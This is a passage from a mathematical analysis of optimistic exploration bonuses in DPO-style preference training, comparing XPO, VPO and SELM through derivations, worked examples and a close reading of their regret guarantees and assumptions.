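\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses the calibration condition. (The published derivation drops a factor of $\beta$ in two intermediate lines, but its final line is the same.) By definition, $J^\star(r)$ is an average over responses from the best policy for $r$, which changes with every candidate reward. The last line instead requires only responses from one fixed distribution, which can be sampled in advance.

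Now replace the reward by its policy, as DPO does. The reference probabilities do not depend on $\pi$ and drop out of the minimization. So does the restriction to $\mathcal R$, because any policy's implicit reward satisfies the condition after adding a suitable constant. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

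Training minimizes this loss, so the new term lowers the average log-probability of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Up to a constant, this average equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cal}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so the term pushes the policy away from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy, the penalty in $J$ works in the opposite direction and keeps the policy close to that same model. The two do not cancel, because the penalty averages over the policy's own responses and the new term averages over the reference policy's.

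Zhang and colleagues derive the same term without restricting the rewards. They subtract the reference policy's average reward inside the maximization, so any added constant cancels, which gives the loss above with $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Xie and colleagues derive it using value functions for partly written responses. Some step like these is essential because substituting the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ alone into $J^\star$ gives $Z(x)=1$, and therefore a value of zero for every policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the bonus is a constant under the usual KL penalty.

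### Where uncertainty enters

The formula for the bonus does not include how often annotators have judged a response. The bonus lowers the probability of responses that are likely under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, even if annotators have rarely judged them.

Uncertainty enters because the DPO loss constrains only some changes to the policy. For one pair of responses, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that minimizing a DPO-style loss gives one equation for two probabilities, so both can rise or both can fall. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination" and attributes it to an oversimplified regularizer in the loss.

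Even a tiny bonus determines whether training makes a policy change that leaves the DPO loss the same, but it has little effect when the change would contradict many comparisons.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 under the reference policy. Annotators have compared A with B many times and preferred each half the time, but nobody has seen C. The policy's log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must stay between −3 and 3, so no probability can change by more than a factor of about 20. Let $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $c$ be the policy's probability of C.

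Because A and B won equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when their implicit rewards are equal, so their probabilities must stay in the ratio 0.60 to 0.39. They share the remaining probability, $1-c$, and each has a log-ratio of $\log\frac{1-c}{0.99}$. The loss is then $\log 2$ per comparison for every value of $c$, so the comparisons provide no information about C.

*The bonus.* Apart from the factor $\alpha\beta$ and a constant, the bonus is the average log-ratio under the reference policy:

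$$G(c)=0.99\log\frac{1-c}{0.99}+0.01\log\frac{c}{0.01}, \qquad G'(c) = -\frac{0.99}{1-c}+\frac{0.01}{c}.$$

At $c=0.01$ the slope is zero and the curve bends downwards on both sides, so the reference policy is the highest point of the curve that training minimizes.

*The two ends.* At the upper limit C has a probability of $0.01\,e^{3}\approx 0.20$, and

$$G = 0.99\log\frac{0.799}{0.99} + 0.01\times 3 \approx -0.212+0.030 = -0.18.$$

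At the lower limit its probability is $0.01\,e^{-3}\approx 0.0005$, and

$$G = 0.99\log\frac{0.9995}{0.99} - 0.01\times 3 \approx 0.009-0.030 = -0.02.$$

So the loss has two minima. In one of them the model writes C a fifth of the time and annotators soon find out how good it is. In the other, C is twenty times rarer than before. (Both are minima of the whole loss as long as $\alpha$ stays below roughly $\beta$ times the number of comparisons. A larger $\alpha$ would also break the tie between A and B.)

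An optimistic estimate can lower the reward of C because the calibration condition requires the rewards to average zero. If the reward of C falls to about $-2.98\beta$, those of A and B must rise to $0.03\beta$, and a policy that writes almost only A and B is worth about $0.02\beta$. Raising the reward of C to $3.18\beta$ lowers the other two by only $0.03\beta$ and gives a best policy worth $0.18\beta$. The bonus favours any spread in the rewards, but most of all a very high reward for a rare response.

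An algorithm that finds the exact minimum, as the theory assumes, chooses the value 0.20. Gradient training may not. At the reference policy the DPO loss is already at its lowest and the slope of the bonus is zero, so training does not move at all. The zero slope is not peculiar to this example. For any network with weights $\theta$, at $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

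If something else has already moved C slightly above 0.01, the bonus raises it further, to 0.20. If C has fallen slightly below 0.01, the bonus lowers it to 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues describe this effect in terms of reward, saying that the gradient lowers a response's probability more strongly when its implicit reward is lower. They see this as a push towards promising regions, which is fair when an untested response's implicit reward happens to be too high, but the same push works against C when its implicit reward is too low.

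The loss is no longer convex, so it can have more than one minimum. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this for XPO and attribute it to the optimism term, which makes the loss nonconvex even for simple policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the weights up to normalization. They expect the optimization to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

The bound on the log-ratios also matters, because without it the total loss has no minimum. $G$ falls towards minus infinity as $c$ approaches one and, much more slowly, as $c$ approaches zero, while the DPO loss stays at $\log 2$ per comparison. In their analyses, Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume a bound on the log-ratio itself, and Cen and colleagues assume one on the size of the parameter vector in a linear reward model. In actual training, the log-ratios probably stay bounded mainly because the number of gradient steps is small.

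### What comparisons of C would change

Suppose that annotators now also compare C with A, and that each again wins half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, increasing C's probability from 0.01 to 0.20 raises the DPO loss by about 0.013 per comparison. The bonus lowers the total loss by $\alpha\beta\times 0.18$, or $0.018\alpha$. The increase therefore no longer lowers the total loss once there are more than about $1.4\alpha$ comparisons. With $\alpha = 1$, two comparisons are enough to keep C at its reference probability, while $\alpha = 10$ takes about fifteen. The effect of the number of comparisons comes from the likelihood, as does the $N$ in the bandit formula.

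Even without such comparisons, if C is a light rewording of A, a neural network may be unable to raise C much without also raising A. The bonus can then have only a small effect. How large an effect it can have depends on the network and the data, and the loss doesn't calculate this.

The bonus does not always promote the uncompared response. If annotators had instead compared only B with C, again evenly, A would be the untested response. Raising A's probability to its limit of 0.98 brings the average log-ratio to −0.91, but cutting it to 0.03 brings the average to −1.45. The lower minimum now moves probability from A to B and C, which annotators have already compared. There is some logic to this, because the comparisons show only that B and C are equally good, and both could still be much better than A. But an upper confidence bound would behave differently, giving A the widest margin.

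### When the sample contains no C

The calculation so far used the exact average over the reference policy's responses. A language model has too many possible responses to compute that average exactly, so training has to estimate it from a sample. In XPO, Xie and colleagues sum $\log\pi$ over the reference responses drawn so far.

Let $q(y)$ be the share of response $y$ in such a sample. If the policy has a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, a gradient step on the bonus changes the score of $y$ in proportion to

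$$\pi(y)-q(y).$$

With the exact average, $q$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the difference is zero at the start. A sample of 50 responses contains no C with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. In that case $q(\text{C})=0$, the difference is 0.01, and the score of C rises from the first step. Since only A and B contribute, the average log-ratio is $\log\frac{1-c}{0.99}$, which falls steadily as C becomes more likely, so only the exploring minimum remains.

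About 31% of samples contain exactly one C. In these samples, C's share is 0.02, twice its true probability, and its score falls. The table gives the average log-ratio in each case, with A and B tied as before.

| Probability of C under the policy | Exact average | 50 responses, no C | 50 responses, one C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

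Even with one C in the sample, the loss is lowest at 0.20, but gradient descent from the reference policy moves toward 0.0005. The direction in which C's probability moves therefore depends on chance. If training drew a new sample for every step, the sampled gradients at the reference policy would cancel on average, because each is an unbiased estimate of a gradient that is zero. Reusing one sample for many steps pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

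Nearly every possible response to a real prompt is missing from the sample. These missing responses have $q(y)=0$, so the bonus raises their scores in proportion to their current probability, regardless of quality. It lowers the score of any sampled response whose share of the sample exceeds its current probability, which includes practically all long sampled responses. A network with shared weights will not follow this rule exactly, because lowering the score of one sampled response also lowers the scores of similar responses.

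DPO already tends to move probability away from the responses in its data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell gradually during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that their bonus makes this drift more selective. Their theorem states that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from the policy that has the lowest implicit reward after a KL penalty is included. But the proof shows that this policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for any setting of the weights. The theorem therefore shows only that the bonus makes the reference policy's responses less likely, which was already clear from the bonus's formula. It does not show that the probability moves to better responses.

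### The opposite sign for a fixed dataset

When no new comparisons will arrive, trying uncertain responses is useless, and an overestimated reward is never corrected. For this case Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the bonus, so that the estimate favours rewards with a low $J^\star$ and the loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log\pi]$. Training now raises the probability of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If these are the chosen responses in the dataset, the extra term is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on example answers. In the three-response example, C now stays at 0.01, the loss has a unique minimum, and the log-ratios need no bound. Cen and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy maximizes its value under the worst-case reward, where rewards count for less the worse they fit the data. The proof swaps the order of a minimum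 over rewards and a maximum over policies, which is possible because the objective is convex in the reward and concave in the policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that guarantees for DPO with such a fine-tuning term require access to the distribution that produced the responses, or to a policy that the data cover well. Developers often have neither. For instance, the widely used UltraFeedback dataset includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Barla and colleagues instead train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data, adjust each policy's zero point, and combine the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response.

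## How XPO, VPO and SELM collect data and apply the bonus

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) treats XPO, VPO and SELM as three implementations of one reward-biased estimate. But they compare different pairs of responses, and their bonuses lower the probability of different text. VPO's experiments with language models also violate a condition its derivation relies on.

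### XPO compares each new response with a reference response

XPO starts with $\pi^{(1)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and no data. Round $t$ has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$, one response $y_t$ from the current policy $\pi^{(t)}$, and one response $\tilde y_t$ from the reference policy.
2. Ask the annotator which is better, and add the pair to those from earlier rounds.
3. Compute the next policy from all the data so far:

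$$\pi^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\Big\}.$$

The reference policy never changes. Each reference response appears in one comparison and in the bonus. The bonus lowers the response's probability, while the DPO loss raises it if the annotator prefers the response and lowers it if the annotator rejects it.

After $T$ rounds, XPO returns whichever of its policies has the highest penalized reward, which a developer can estimate on validation data. The last policy may not be the best, because an optimistic policy can do badly in a round where it tries responses that turn out to be poor. The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, and the best policy's shortfall is no larger than that average.

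In their three-round experiment, Xie and colleagues kept $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fixed to the base model and used an existing preference model as the annotator. They note that the guarantees still hold with fewer, larger rounds. The algorithm requires one response in each pair to come from the reference model, but they describe the pairs as drawn from $\pi^{(t)}$, so the experiment may not have met this requirement.

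### A response as a sequence of decisions

The derivation of the bonus treated a complete response as a single choice. Xie and colleagues instead treat writing a response as a sequence of decisions, one per token. The state $s_h$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_h$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_h$ with that token added. Each token earns a reward $r_h$, but the annotator's preference depends only on the total, $r(x,y)$.

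Let $f(s,a)$ be any guess at what writing token $a$ in state $s$ is worth, including everything that follows. It defines a value for each state and a policy:

$$V_f(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{f(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_f(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(f(s,a)-V_f(s))/\beta}.$$

These are the earlier formulas for $\beta\log Z$ and the best policy, applied to a single token. A correct guess would equal the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The discrepancy is called the Bellman error:

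$$e_h = f(s_h,a_h) - \big(V_f(s_{h+1}) + r_h\big).$$

Taking the logarithm of $\pi_f$ and substituting for $f$ gives, for each token,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} = r_h + e_h + V_f(s_{h+1}) - V_f(s_h).$$

Summed over the whole response, the values in the middle cancel and the value after the last token is zero. What remains is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V_f(x) + \sum_h e_h.$$

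So the implicit reward of any such policy equals the true reward, minus a value that depends only on the prompt, plus the Bellman errors. For the best policy, these errors are zero. The correct $f$ is usually written $Q^*$. Xie and colleagues call DPO a form of implicit $Q^*$-approximation because fitting the comparisons shrinks the errors without training a separate value function. The loss compares only the totals for two responses, so errors at individual tokens can remain if they cancel within a response.

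The identity also gives another reading of the bonus. When the errors are small,

$$V_f(x) \approx r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_f(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}.$$

The true reward of a reference response does not depend on the policy being trained. Lowering the probability of $\tilde y$ therefore raises the policy's implicit value for the prompt, as optimism requires.

For text generation, the token-level view leads to the same loss as before. Cen and colleagues also worked out a token-level version of VPO, and the algorithm did not change. The benefit of the token-level view is that XPO's guarantee covers any process in which the current state and action determine the next state, even if the learner does not know the transition rule.

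### Why chance events break the identity

Suppose a model sends a query to a search tool, and the tool returns a useful page half the time. Transcripts with the useful page have reward 1, and the others have reward 0. The policy's log-ratio depends only on what the model wrote, so two transcripts with the same query have the same implicit reward. DPO predicts that annotators will prefer each transcript half the time, but under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer the one with the useful page 73% of the time.

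In general, the model has to choose a token before it knows the next state, so the correct $f$ contains the average of $V_f(s_{h+1})$ over what might happen. The identity for one response then gains an extra term for each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_f(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big] - V_f(s_{h+1}).$$

This term measures luck and averages to zero whatever policy the model follows, so the identity still holds on average. But the DPO loss fits each comparison separately, so it treats luck as an error in the policy. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict their results to deterministic transitions and think that random ones would require a different objective. Transitions are deterministic within a single uninterrupted answer, but generally not in a conversation, because the user replies between the model's turns.

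### Why XPO draws one response from the reference policy

XPO's analysis splits the shortfall of a policy into two parts. Let $\Delta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - r^*(x,y)$ be the gap between the policy's implicit reward and the true reward. For any distribution $\nu$ over responses,

$$J^\star(r^*) - J(r^*,\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\nu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi^*(\tilde y\mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\nu}\big[\Delta(y)-\Delta(\tilde y)\big].$$

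The first expectation is large when the policy underestimates the best attainable value, and the bonus keeps it small. The second is the policy's error in predicting the reward difference between one of its own responses and one from $\nu$. When $\nu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, XPO trains on almost the same kind of pair, with one response from an earlier policy and one from the reference policy. The reference response has the same distribution in every round, so it cancels from the ratio that the proof has to bound, leaving only the change from the earlier policies to the new one.

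Xie and colleagues also state, without giving an example, that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration at small $\beta$ even if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has good coverage. The following example shows how. Suppose response A has reward 1, response C has reward 0, and the reference policy writes each half the time. The annotator prefers C to A in 27% of comparisons. Suppose this happens in the first comparison, and the fitted reward puts C one unit above A. At $\beta=0.05$, the new policy writes A about twice in a billion responses. Two draws from this policy differ about once in 240 million rounds, and until they do, the annotator compares C with C and the error remains. XPO would compare C with A in about half of all rounds and would soon correct the error.

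Reference responses also have a drawback, because once the model is much better than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its responses win nearly every comparison and the labels carry little information. This objection helped motivate the later method SE-POPO.

XPO also works when the response $\tilde y$ comes from any other fixed policy instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or from an even mixture of all the policies so far. With the mixture, the bonus lowers the probability of text that the model itself wrote in earlier rounds. The general form of the theorem covers the mixture, but Xie and colleagues prove the bound in terms of coverability only for a fixed source.

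### VPO draws both responses from the current model

In each round, VPO samples two responses from $\pi^{(t)}$, asks the annotator to choose between them, and adds the pair to the data. It then minimizes the loss derived earlier, whose bonus lowers the average log-probability of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The reference policy stays fixed. The algorithm does not specify which policy to return, and its guarantee concerns the total regret of the policies it used.

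This sampling scheme fails in the example with A and C, and adding the bonus does not fix it. With $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bonus in this example is the average of $\log\pi(\text{A})$ and $\log\pi(\text{C})$. Making either response extremely rare lowers this average equally, so the one misleading comparison makes A the rare one. VPO's regret bound is consistent with such failures because it contains a factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

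In effect, the bonus favours rewards for which the best attainable value far exceeds the average reward under the calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy, these are the rewards under which the best policy would improve most on the starting model. Cen and colleagues used the reference policy in their bandit simulations, and they interpret XPO and SELM as VPO with other choices of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$.

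For language models, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is instead the collection of responses that the annotator rejected during training. This collection changes as the model changes, although the derivation requires a calibration policy that is fixed and independent of the algorithm. This choice also changes what the bonus rewards. The best policy can gain a large advantage over the rejected responses if the reward estimate rates them even lower, without any optimism about untested responses. Some of the probability taken from rejected responses may move to new ones, but the bonus does not direct it there.

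DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, but this effect weakens as the implicit reward gap between the two responses grows. The effect of the bonus does not depend on the gap. In the first of two set-ups, a small PaLM 2 model learned to summarize Reddit posts while a larger one labelled its new pairs. Training stored the labelled pairs in a buffer and drew rejected responses from it for the bonus. The bonus could therefore keep lowering the probability of responses that the larger model had rejected long before, which at least discourages repeating them.

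Cen and colleagues also reduced the weight of the bonus during training. They set it to $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\text{steps}}$, with $\alpha$ equal to 0.1 or 0.01, so it had fallen to about $\alpha/71$ by the last of the 5,000 steps.

The other set-up used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with a chosen and a rejected response for each. Cen and colleagues ran one round of ordinary DPO on a quarter of the prompts, then three rounds of VPO on the rest, with labels from PairRM, a small ranking model. They tried ranking one new response against the dataset's two, and two new responses against each other. They reported results from the better checkpoint.

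### SELM ranks one new response against two old ones

SELM begins with an optimization on two levels. The outer level chooses a reward function, and the inner level finds the best response under it:

$$\max_r\;\max_y\;\big\{\alpha\,r(x,y) - \ell(r)\big\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues then replace the single response with a policy, subtract the average reward of the reference policy and add the KL penalty:

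$$\max_r\Big\{-\ell(r) + \alpha\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum is $\mathbb{E}_x[\beta\log Z(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$. As noted earlier, the first term is zero for the implicit reward, so the SELM bonus comes entirely from the second term, the subtracted average reward under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

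The practical algorithm divides UltraFeedback into equal portions and uses one per round:

1. For each prompt, generate one new response $y$ with the latest model.
2. Let PairRM rank $y$ together with the dataset's chosen and rejected responses. Keep the best and the worst of the three as the new pair.
3. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss plus $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$.
4. Make the trained model the reference policy for the next round.

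The model from the last round is the output. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler update on their DPO baseline. This update compared $y$ only with the chosen response and used the result to replace one response in the old pair, but it worked less well.

The bonus lowers the probability of $y$ whatever its rank. When $y$ is ranked last, DPO lowers it too. When $y$ is in the middle, it isn't in the DPO pair, so only the bonus acts on it directly. When $y$ is ranked first, DPO raises its log-probability with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the implicit reward gap between the best and worst responses, while the bonus lowers it with weight $\alpha$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the value used for one of the two models, DPO's push is 50 times stronger at the start of a round, when $g=0$. The bonus outweighs DPO only when $g$ exceeds 4.6, where the model already predicts a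 99% preference for $y$, so for top-ranked responses the bonus mostly limits overconfidence.

Replacing the reference policy also weakens the KL penalty with each round. If the estimated reward $r$ stayed the same and every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference policy. Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would then produce the same policy as one round at $\beta\approx0.033$.

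The version of SELM with a regret bound is closer to XPO. It keeps all earlier comparisons and pairs a response from the latest model with one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its proof uses a single $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout, but its pseudocode still replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ after each round, which would make both responses come from the same model.

### What SELM's gradient and Theorem 5.1 establish

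Zhang and colleagues argue that their bonus singles out text with low implicit reward. One argument starts from the contribution of the bonus to the gradient that training follows:

$$-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[e^{-\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The exponential equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so it gives more weight to responses with low implicit reward and exactly offsets how often the model samples each response. The formula therefore equals the average over reference responses. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses 50% each, and the current model gives them 80% and 20%. The weights are then 0.625 and 2.5, and multiplying each by the model's probability gives 0.5, the reference probability.

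Theorem 5.1 is a more formal version of the claim. As noted earlier, it shows only that reference responses become less likely, not that the bonus singles out low-reward text. For any setting $\rho$ of the network's weights, the theorem defines a policy that minimizes implicit reward subject to a KL penalty:

$$\pi^{\min}_\rho = \arg\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r_\rho(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\rho)\Big\}.$$

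The theorem states that minimizing the bonus is the same as minimizing the average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over responses from $\pi^{\min}_\rho$. To see why, solve for the policy. The minimizer is proportional to $\pi_\rho\,e^{-\hat r_\rho/\beta}$, and substituting $\hat r_\rho = \beta\log(\pi_\rho/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives

$$\pi^{\min}_\rho(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\rho(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\rho(y\mid x)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

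The "minimum-reward" policy is the reference policy, whatever $\rho$ is. The two sides of the theorem are the same expression.

A small case shows how misleading the name is. Let $\beta=1$, with these probabilities for three responses:

| Response | Reference policy | $\pi_\rho$ | Implicit reward | $\pi^{\min}_\rho$ | Minimizer with half the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
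| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The policy $\pi^{\min}_\rho$ gives half its probability to A, which has the highest implicit reward, and only a fifth to C, which has the lowest. If the KL penalty were halved, the minimizer would favour C, but the theorem would no longer hold because it requires the penalty's weight to be exactly $\beta$.

### Comparing the values of α

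The published values of $\alpha$ are on different scales. With $n$ comparisons, VPO sums $n$ DPO losses but uses a single average for the bonus, multiplied by an extra factor of $\beta$. XPO sums both terms, and SELM averages both. If we divide each loss by $n$ where the terms are summed, the bonus has a weight per comparison of $\alpha$ in XPO and SELM, and $\alpha\beta/n$ in VPO.

After conversion to a per-comparison weight, the theoretical recommendations for VPO and XPO both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$ over a run of $T$ rounds, even though the recommended $\alpha$ itself grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ for VPO and shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ for XPO. VPO's practical schedule also follows the $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

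It also brings the weights used in the experiments closer together. SELM used 0.001 for the model based on Zephyr and 0.0001 for the one based on Llama 3. VPO started at 0.1, but if its summarization runs averaged both terms over each batch, the weight per comparison started at 0.01 with $\beta=0.1$ and averaged about 0.0003 over the 5,000 steps. That average is between SELM's two values.

| | XPO | VPO | SELM |
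|---|---|---|---|
| New responses per prompt | One from the current model, one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Two from the current model | One from the current model, ranked against two from the dataset |
| Annotator in the language-model experiments | Existing preference model | Larger PaLM 2 model, or PairRM | PairRM |
| Comparisons in the DPO loss, as the algorithm is written | All rounds so far | All rounds so far | Current portion only |
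| Responses that the bonus pushes down | Stored reference responses | Responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$; rejected ones in the language-model experiments | The new response, whatever its rank |
| Reference policy | Fixed | Fixed | Replaced after every round |
| Policy returned | Best on validation data | Not specified | Last |
| Bonus weight per comparison | $\alpha$ | $\alpha\beta/n$ | $\alpha$ |
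| Equivalent $\alpha$ on VPO's scale | $n\alpha/\beta$ | $\alpha$ | $n\alpha/\beta$ |

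## What the regret guarantees assume

XPO, VPO and SELM each have a theorem that bounds how much value the method loses while it learns. In all three, the average loss per round shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. But the constants in these bounds become enormous for realistic rewards, and the language-model experiments with all three methods do not meet the theorems' conditions.

### The three theorems

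Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ its size, and $\delta$ the maximum probability that a guarantee fails. The sign $\lesssim$ omits numerical constants, and $\widetilde O$ also omits logarithmic factors.

*XPO.* Xie and colleagues assume that $\Pi$ contains the best policy $\pi^*$, and that $|\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))| \le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in $\Pi$, every prompt and every response. No implicit reward is then larger than $V_{\max}$ in size. Let $R_{\max}$ be the reward range and $C_{\text{cov}}$ the coverability of $\Pi$, defined below. If

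$$\alpha = c\,\frac{\beta}{(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T\,C_{\text{cov}}}}$$

for a certain numerical constant $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns satisfies

$$J(r^*,\pi^*) - J(r^*,\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

*VPO.* Cen and colleagues assume a linear reward, $r^*(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta^*\rangle$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ features with length at most 1, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. The reward averages zero under the calibration policy, and neither $\theta^*$ nor any estimate of it is longer than $C$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of $\pi_{\text{cal}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is 1 when the two policies are the same. With

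$$\alpha = e^{-(2C + C/\beta)}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\kappa\min\{d\log T,\,T\}}},$$

the guarantee, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \widetilde O\Big(e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T}\Big).$$

*SELM.* Zhang and colleagues also assume that $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$, and that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|\le B$ throughout. (They write $R_{\max}$ for $B$, although it limits log-ratios and not rewards.) With $\alpha = 2e^{-2B}\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/(d_P T)}$, they obtain

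$$\text{Regret} \;\lesssim\; e^{B}\sqrt{d_P\,T\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

$d_P$ is a preference version of the generalized eluder coefficient. It measures how large a policy's errors on new pairs can be when its errors on past pairs are small. For log-linear policies with $d$ features, it is of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues credit the proof technique to Xie and colleagues.

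SELM's theorem contains no explicit $e^{1/\beta}$, but its assumptions imply one. Under the best policy, the log-ratios of two responses differ by their reward difference divided by $\beta$. If $\Pi$ contains that policy, $B$ must be at least $R_{\max}/(2\beta)$. Similarly, VPO's rewards lie between $-C$ and $C$, so $C$ must be at least $R_{\max}/2$. The table gives the exponential factors at $\beta=0.1$, with $B$ and $C$ at these minimum values.

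| Reward range | How often annotators prefer the best response to the worst | XPO: $e^{2R_{\max}}$ | VPO: $e^{2C+C/\beta}$ | SELM: $e^{B}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7 | 400 | 150 |
| 2 | 88% | 55 | 160,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,000 | $10^{13}$ | $7\times10^{10}$ |

For example, with $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, VPO's loss in a single round can never exceed $4C$, whatever it does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem improves on this limit only after about 1.7 billion times $\kappa d$ rounds, which is around 7 trillion rounds for $d=4{,}000$ features and $\kappa=1$. By comparison, UltraFeedback has 61,000 prompts.

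XPO's bound also contains $\log|\Pi|$. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. Counting settings usually gives a far too pessimistic bound for neural networks, and Xie and colleagues note that standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes by replacing the count with a finer measure of size. None of the three theorems gives a useful number for a real training run, but they are more informative about which quantities make exploration hard.

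### How the proof for XPO works

The identity behind XPO's sampling rule splits the shortfall of the policy $\pi^{(t)}$ in round $t$ into a value gap and a prediction error. The value gap is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi^{(t)}/\pi^*)]$, which is positive when $\pi^{(t)}$ understates what the best policy could achieve. The prediction error is the average of $D_t$. To compute $D_t$, take one response from $\pi^{(t)}$ and one from the reference policy, and subtract the true difference in their rewards from the difference that $\pi^{(t)}$ implies. The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds.

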